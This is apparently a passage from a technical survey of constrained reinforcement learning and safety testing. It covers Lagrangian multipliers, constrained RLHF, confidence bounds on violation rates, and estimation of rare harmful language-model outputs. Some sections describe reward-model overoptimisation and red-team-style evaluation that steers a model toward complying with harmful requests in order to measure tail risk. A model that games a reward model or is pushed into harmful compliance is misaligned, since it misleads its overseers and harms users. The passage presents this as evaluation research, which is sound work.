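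The theorem assumes that training can choose from all possible policies. If a neural network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, a multiplier of 1 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the gap is at most 2, while the discounted return can be as high as 100. But Paternain and colleagues note that typical networks output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of an action distribution, so they cannot match every policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can also reappear when the limit must hold under uncertain transition probabilities.

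Even with equal values, training may end with a policy that breaks the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. As with the warehouse robot, the correct multipliers (here both 1) give every policy the same penalised reward, including one that never leaves the first region.

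Their solution keeps updating the multipliers after training. The policy receives them as part of its state, and whenever the agent has spent too little time in a region, that region's multiplier rises and leads the agent to return. The long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met them. The guarantee allows long stretches of violation as long as later slack offsets them, so the method suits a patrol robot better than a robot whose daily damage matters.

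### A final policy that meets the limit

Another option is to pick one of the policies from training at random, as ApproPO does. In the usual columns of the robot example, the policies from updates 4 to 18 average about 3.1 crossings, but seven of the fifteen exceed the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the policy picked may violate the constraint badly.

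Adding an entropy bonus gives each multiplier a unique best policy, as in the earlier two-action problem. With a good initial policy and one policy update for each multiplier update, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Solving the penalised problem accurately each time reduces the growth to 1/ε², or 4 times as many updates to halve the error. Unlike many earlier results, these do not require that an episode can start in any state, but they cover only policies stored as a table or built from linear features, not neural networks.

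An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty on violations. The penalty alone leaves the policy slightly over the limit, and the multiplier removes the remaining violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method's last policy converges for the same simple policy classes. With neural networks on robot tasks, the method performed about as well as CPO and a standard Lagrangian method, so its advantage over them is mainly theoretical.

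Some operators also want a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training and switches it off afterwards. It also penalises large multipliers, which has the same effect as a quadratic penalty on violations. Under assumptions about the shape of the objective, the final policy converges to the best deterministic one. An earlier method that trained without noise had a bound of 1/ε^18 samples.

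Under a constraint, the best deterministic policy can earn much less reward than the best randomized one. With a deterministic policy, the warehouse robot would have to avoid the bay completely and would earn 10 a day instead of 13. The gap is smaller for continuous actions such as steering, where a slight adjustment can bring the cost within the limit.

### Specifying behaviour as rates

Designers also need limits that they can state without experimenting first. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem for video game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time, and avoiding low energy 99% of the time. The researchers first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights for each requirement. With only the first two requirements, 2 of 49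 training runs produced an agent that met both and performed well, but none of the 343 runs with all three requirements produced an agent that met them all and performed well.

An alternative is to give each behaviour an indicator cost, which is 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost over a batch of steps is the rate of the behaviour. "In lava at most 1% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01, and requiring the opposite behaviour only means swapping 0 and 1. The multipliers then replace the search over weights.

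Ordinary multipliers can grow without bound if a constraint takes a long time to satisfy. Roy and colleagues normalise them with

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

where training adjusts the parameters zₖ, and the main reward gets the weight left over, λ₀ = 1 − Σ λₖ. With five constraints and all parameters at 0, the reward and each constraint have a weight of 1/6. If one parameter rises to 5, its constraint takes 97% of the weight and the reward keeps less than 1%.

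One test of multiplier normalisation required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers. Even with normalisation, though, an impossible constraint can take nearly all the weight away from the task.

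Feasible constraints can also keep an agent from learning its task. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, the agent met each of five constraints when trained on one at a time, but when trained on all five together, it met them and failed to reach its goal. They added a sixth constraint, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and weighted the main reward by either its own weight or this success constraint's multiplier, whichever was larger. This "bootstrap constraint" strengthens the main reward while the agent is still failing. The agent then met all the requirements, and learned the task faster than with an ordinary success constraint. The method also worked with four behavioural constraints on a much larger game map, where training took up to 50 million steps.

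Like other limits on visit frequencies, limits on these rates do not control single episodes. In the smaller environment, however, Roy and colleagues let the agent observe the current episode's rates.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to GRPO and tests it on a grid, simulated driving and mathematics problems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which interferes with the multipliers. Suppose that 8 of 16 outputs are correct and one breaks a rule, so the standard deviations are 0.5 for the reward and 0.24 for the violation. If the program adds the two signals with equal weights and then normalises the total, the rule has only about half as much influence as the reward. Changing any multiplier also rescales everything else. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each signal separately and then weight them. This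 no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, but it made training more stable and kept the agents closer to their limits.

### Holding reward-model scores at chosen levels

A reward model predicts human judgements well only up to a certain score, above which higher scores can go with worse answers. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use multipliers to keep scores from passing that point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, rewarding it with one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching that reference's intent. As training increased either score, the average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity first rose and then fell.

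One method first finds the combination of scores at which the evaluation peaks, then trains the model to reach those scores while staying as close as possible to the original model. This is much like the moment-constraint problem of Khalifa and colleagues, but with scores in place of yes-or-no features. One version requires each score to at least reach its target, so the multiplier on each constraint is never negative. The other requires each score to equal its target and allows multipliers between −1 and 1. If a score overshoots, its multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

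Both versions did better in evaluation than standard training with fixed weights. The equality version did slightly better than the other and kept both scores near their targets, while the other version's intent score drifted past its target. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Finding the targets took ten preliminary training runs, though a search within a single run also worked well. The experiments used one small model and no human judges, and every method needed some access to the evaluation it was meant to improve.

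The theory behind this method covers only the average over training, while developers release the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses this gap for constrained RLHF. Its analysis of a simple game shows why the gap matters. In the robot example, if λ and the policy were updated simultaneously, each using the other's old value, the swings would grow by about 10% per update until they reached the ends of the range. The paper's "optimistic" method uses a prediction of the next gradient to correct each update. The final policy converges to the best one if training can set every response's probability directly. With a neural network, it only gets within a distance of the best policy that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

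*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only above the limit. The designer has to choose a high enough weight in advance. For the robot, any weight above 1 works, because an extra crossing still gains reward below the limit but loses reward above it. But adjustable multipliers don't always swing badly. In a language-model experiment in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and fell once it was under.

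### What distributional constraints add

The multiplier is harder to adjust when the constraint limits rare outcomes, because most batches contain little information about them. Suppose a chance constraint allows 1% of episodes to exceed the budget, and the policy exceeds it in 2%. In about 40% of 100-episode batches, the measured rate is 1% or less, so the multiplier stays the same or falls even though the true rate is twice the limit. A proportional term would pass this noise directly to the penalty, which is why Stooke and colleagues smooth their cost estimates.

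Collecting more episodes reduces the noise but brings back the delay. Roy and colleagues found that updating the multipliers often, using a large store of data that included older policies' behaviour, caused significant overshoot. In their smaller environment, they settled on using the latest 2,000 steps. 2,000 steps are enough to measure a rate of 1% per step, but would contain only two episodes of a 1,000-step task.

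A CVaR limit also has a threshold that must be updated as the policy changes. Suppose α is 5%, the limit is 15 and the threshold s is 20, left over from an earlier policy. The policy has improved, and no episode now has a cost above 10. The estimate s + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − s)] is still 20, so the multiplier keeps rising although the policy is well within the limit. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold takes 50 updates to fall to 15, and the growing penalty makes the policy more cautious throughout. Mixing policies does not solve the problem either, because a mixture can break a CVaR limit that each policy meets.

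Comparing a policy with a reference distribution adds a second source of error. A dominance constraint on a language model's costs requires samples from both the model being trained and the reference model. With 100 responses from each, the estimate of each distribution's top 1% depends on a single response. The estimate also changes with the prompts in the batch. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round, the permitted change from the original model grows. For example, if each round allows any output to become at most twice as likely, three rounds allow it to become up to eight times as likely as under the original model.

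Nor can a higher multiplier bring back a kind of output that has vanished from the samples.

### Safe after training and safe throughout

An ordinary CMDP constrains the final policy. Stooke and colleagues pose a stricter problem, in which every policy during training must meet the limit. They measure failure by adding up the violations across updates, so slack at one update cannot offset excess at another. Over the 18 updates in the robot example, this total is 28 for the usual method and 10 for the damped one. Even a method that ends exactly at the limit may have exceeded it earlier in training. Many convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, which makes such violations more likely.

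The standard a designer needs depends on where training takes place. A game character that falls into simulated lava while learning harms nobody, so only the finished character needs to meet the constraint. A robot that learns in a working warehouse can injure someone on its first day, so it has to start from a safe policy, and each update has to be small enough, or tested well enough, to keep it safe. Sauté RL offers no such protection during training. A policy that meets its limit once training noise is turned off may also have exceeded that limit throughout training, while the noise was on.

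Even if every policy meets a chance constraint, many episodes can go over budget during training. With 1,000 updates, 100 episodes per update and an allowed probability of 1%, the constraint permits up to 1,000 episodes over budget on average. If the designer can accept only ten, the limit has to apply to training as a whole, which here means an average violation probability of at most 0.01% per episode.

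## Testing whether a trained policy meets its constraint

A policy can break its constraint even if the constrained quantity, as measured at the end of training, is under the limit. Training batches are too small to measure rare events, and many come from earlier versions of the policy. So the developer has to freeze the policy and run it on new episodes.

### How many episodes a claim needs

If the true violation probability is p, the chance of no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

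p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing at 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or 4,600 at 99% confidence. A single violation in 3,000 episodes raises the 95% bound to 0.16%. The 500 violation-free pendulum episodes of Sootla and colleagues came from five training runs, with 100 episodes for each policy. They bound the average violation rate of the five policies at 0.6%, but the bound for any one policy is 3%.

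Policies that meet their constraint often fail a test that allows no violations. If the limit on the violation rate is 0.1% and the test runs 3,000 episodes, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.05% fails 78% of the time. A test with 30,000 episodes can allow up to 20 violations at the same confidence, and the same policy then passes 92% of the time.

CVaR needs even more data, because ten thousand episodes leave only 100 for the average of the worst 1%. Suppose costs above the 99% quantile exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 10. The standard error of the CVaR is then about 1.4. Treating the 100 costs as an ordinary sample would give 1.0, which is too low because the quantile is also an estimate. A larger problem is that the sample may contain none of the rare, very large costs. A cost of a million with a probability of one in 100,000 would be absent from 90%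 of such tests, yet it would add about 1,000 to the CVaR. Without a known maximum cost, no confidence bound on CVaR is valid for every distribution.

### Measuring distance from a target mix

Constraints on proportions pose a different problem because even a perfect sampler appears to miss its target. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 50% by four percentage points on average. The expected total variation distance from the target grows with the number of outcomes. With 500 samples, a perfect sampler's expected distance from an even split is about 0.05 over ten answers and 0.17 over a hundred.

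Arabi and colleagues correct for the limited number of draws by simulating a perfect sampler with the same number and subtracting its average distance to the target from the model's. They exclude responses that name no valid outcome and report the share of such responses separately, because a model could otherwise get a good score while answering half the prompts with nonsense.

The subtraction removes too much when the model does differ from its target. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, its true distance from fair is 0.10, and the average measured distance over 100 tosses is also about 0.10, because errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Subtracting 0.04 leaves 0.06. The developer can check whether a model differs from its target at all by comparing its measured distance with the full range of distances simulated for a model that matches the target. In about 6% of simulations,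 100 tosses of a fair coin give a number of heads at least ten away from 50, so 60 heads is only weak evidence of bias.

### A training method that can refuse to return a model

High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) makes a safety test part of the training procedure. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, divide the prompts into two sets. They train a candidate model on one set with a stricter form of Safe RLHF's constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. The candidate then answers the prompts in the other set, a cost model scores the m responses, and the program computes

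U = mean + t · (standard deviation / √m)

where t depends on the allowed error probability δ and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and large m. If U is within the limit, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. Suppose the limit is 0 and 4,000 responses have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 5. U is then just above 0, so the program refuses to return the model even though its measured average is within the limit.

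The test guarantees that at most a fraction δ of all runs return a model that breaks the limit. The fraction of returned models that break it can be higher than δ, because some runs return no model. If every candidate broke the limit, for example, the few that passed the test would all break it too.

In 30 runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit on a large held-out dataset. This bounds the failure rate at 9.5%, just under the promised 10%, but the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed its test, so the experiment shows nothing about how often the method refuses to return a model. In another experiment, with one run per threshold, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on the average cost, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The extra caution did not make the model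 less helpful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and by 46 to 29 for harmlessness.

HC-RLHF tests the average cost, not the tail, and its bound assumes that the sample average is roughly normal. This assumption can fail for policy B, which costs 100 in 1% of episodes. About 37% of 100-episode batches contain no costly episode. In those batches, the mean and standard deviation are both 0, so U is 0 and policy B passes a limit of 0.5, although its true average cost is 1. Chittepu and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which avoids this error when costs have a known range, but for costs between 0 and 100 it adds about 12 to the mean of 100 episodes at 95% confidence. A developer with a chance constraint can keep the data split and the refusal, and score each response 1 if its cost exceeds the budget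 and 0 otherwise. An exact binomial bound then applies without assuming normality.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers usually save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and release the best one. If they use the same test to choose the checkpoint and to certify it, the simple bound no longer holds. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a violation rate of 0.2%, twice the limit. Each has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without a violation. If their results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes, and the developer would choose that one. If all the rates were exactly at the limit, at least one checkpoint would almost certainly pass.

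One remedy is to divide the 5% error probability among the checkpoints. For 100 checkpoints, the bound after n episodes without a violation rises from 3/n to 7.6/n, so each checkpoint needs about 7,600 episodes instead of 3,000 to reach a bound of 0.1%. Choosing the checkpoint on one dataset and testing it once on another, as HC-RLHF does, usually takes fewer episodes. If the checkpoint fails and the developer retrains and tests again on the same data, the error probability can again exceed 5%. The certificates of Lu and Yi avoid this problem because they hold for every policy at once.

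### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A language model that answers a billion prompts will show failures too rare for a test of 3,000 responses to find. Importance sampling makes such failures more common during the test, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. The tester samples from another distribution, the proposal, and weights each failure by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal. If failures have a probability of 0.001% under the model and 10% under the proposal, a thousand samples from the proposal will contain about 100 failures, with an average weight of 0.0001. Finding as many by sampling from the model itself would take about ten million responses.

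Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's most likely output on random text. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion samples, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times. Two versions of importance sampling did best. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did worse, but still better than ordinary sampling.

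The scores in this comparison were calculated after a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that without this correction, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their method approaches the rare event in stages, keeping the most promising activations and generating new ones near them. If 10% of samples pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The best extrapolation method from the earlier study tended to overestimate, and the staged method's estimates were centred closer to the truth. But the extrapolation method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, so a safety tester who worries more about underestimating a risk may prefer it.

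Both studies cover only single tokens, chosen without randomness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a complete response is harmful. Its proposal distribution is the same language model with a vector added to its activations to make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights.

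Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that draw a harmful answer over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting results over many attempts from a few, and allocates more samples to harder problems.

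### Forecasting from the worst test inputs

A tester can also extrapolate from near misses, without having to provoke severe failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model responds harmfully to each test prompt. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest p among a larger number of prompts. Suppose the highest p is about 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest p will be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

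Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts and assumed that the kinds of prompt stay the same.

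Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a less favourable result on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Such errors can occur when a rare kind of prompt appears in deployment but not in the test, so that the line describes only the ordinary prompts. They can also occur when the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line.

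Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate, whereas EVO models the tail to limit cost. During training, they repeatedly forecast results on a large set of inputs from a small one and use the forecast error as the training loss, but ignore any part of the update that would make the model riskier. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model must not reveal a password, and 14-fold for an agent avoiding traps on a grid. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

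### What a table of average costs leaves out

Many of the robot experiments described earlier used Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced for comparing safe training methods. In the five tasks that *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses, for example, a simple robot or car drives to goals, pushes an object or presses buttons. The simulator gives a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe events such as entering a hazard. Researchers usually report the average return and cost per episode.

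Such a table cannot show whether a policy meets a limit on the tail. If the average cost is 19 and the budget is 25, up to 76% of episodes could exceed the budget, and the worst tenth could average 190. In Tetteh and Fleming's test of CPO, with the same average and budget, the worst tenth averaged 139. A "±" in the table does not help if it shows how much the averages vary between training runs, because two runs of policy B can have nearly the same average.

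The simulator already records the cost of every episode, so researchers could publish the full list, or at least the violation rate and CVaR, without running anything new. They also need to say whether they compute CVaR over whole episodes or, like Lee and colleagues, over single steps.

### Wrong labels, changed inputs and dependent episodes

All these bounds assume that the recorded cost is correct. A classifier might catch 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, it flags 1.08% of all responses, and nearly all of these are false alarms. Even with no false alarms, 3,000 responses without a flag would bound the true rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%, because the classifier misses a fifth of harmful responses. People can estimate both kinds of error by labelling random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses. Missed harm takes the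 most labelling, because 3,000 sampled unflagged responses must all prove harmless to bound the harmful share of unflagged responses at 0.1%.

The labelled responses must come from the new policy, because training favours harmful responses that the cost model misses. HC-RLHF tests its candidate policy with the cost model used in training, so its guarantee covers that model's scores and not harm as people would judge it. Chittepu and colleagues also tested RAD with the cost model used in training. Angell and colleagues rely on automated judges too, and do not correct for the judges' mistakes.

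A correct test result can stop being valid if the inputs change after release. Suppose 1% of test prompts are of a kind that causes a violation 5% of the time, and the rest cause one 0.01% of the time. The overall violation rate is 0.06%, but it rises to 1% if the risky kind grows to 20% of prompts. A large difference in violation rates between kinds of input is a sign of this risk, so the developer should report the rates separately and test extra examples of rare kinds. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated one-in-eight-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but the chance was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

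Dependent episodes make a test look larger than it is. If 3,000 episodes come from 30 warehouse layouts, and the layout determines whether the robot collides, the test contains only 30 independent results. A test with no collisions then puts an upper bound of about 10% on the share of layouts that cause them. If violations occur and cluster in a few layouts, the developer can see the dependence and allow for it by resampling whole layouts when computing the confidence interval. A test with no violations can't reveal the dependence this way, so the developer has to use many layouts from the start. The same applies to a language model that gives many responses to a few prompts. Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts on "unseen" requests, but their random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which made the task easier.

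### A report for one policy

Suppose a delivery robot's cost may exceed 25 in at most 1% of episodes and must average at most 50 over the worst 1%. The developer chooses a checkpoint using separate data, then runs it once in each of 10,000 randomly generated layouts. The cost is 0 in 6,000 episodes, 10 in 3,000, 20 in 920, 40 in 70 and 100 in 10.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence bound | Requirement |
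|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5.22 | at most 5.35 | – |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | 0.80% | at most 0.96% | at most 1% |
| CVaR of episode cost, α = 1% | 42 | at most 47 | at most 50 |
| Goals reached per episode | 18.4 | at least 18.2 | – |

The last row is necessary because a robot that never moves would pass every cost test. The developer should also give the figure for a policy trained with an ordinary limit on average cost. If that policy reaches 20.1 goals, the tail constraints reduce performance by about 8%.

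For the CVaR bound, the developer fixed a threshold of 20 in an earlier trial. As in training, 20 + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − 20)] is never below the true CVaR. The average excess over 20 is 0.22, with an upper bound of 0.27, so the bound on the CVaR is 20 + 0.27/0.01 = 47. This bound uses a normal approximation, so it could miss a rare disaster. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, and episodes that costly occur with a probability of 0.03%, there is a 5% chance that none would appear in the test, yet they would add about 29 to the CVaR. The report should therefore describe the CVaR result as an estimate, not a guarantee.

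Testing two requirements doesn't need the correction used for testing many checkpoints, because the robot has to pass both tests. If the bound is valid, a robot that violates either requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement.

The measured violation rate also depends on the sensor that records the cost. Suppose people watch recordings of 3,000 episodes that the sensor classified as within budget, and find no violations. Up to 0.10% of such episodes could still be missed violations, which raises the bound from 0.96% to 1.06%, just over the 1% limit. If they also watch the 80 recorded violations and find that 15 were sensor errors, the bound on recorded violations falls to 0.80%. Adding the possible misses gives 0.90%, with a joint confidence of at least 90%, so the robot meets the limit.
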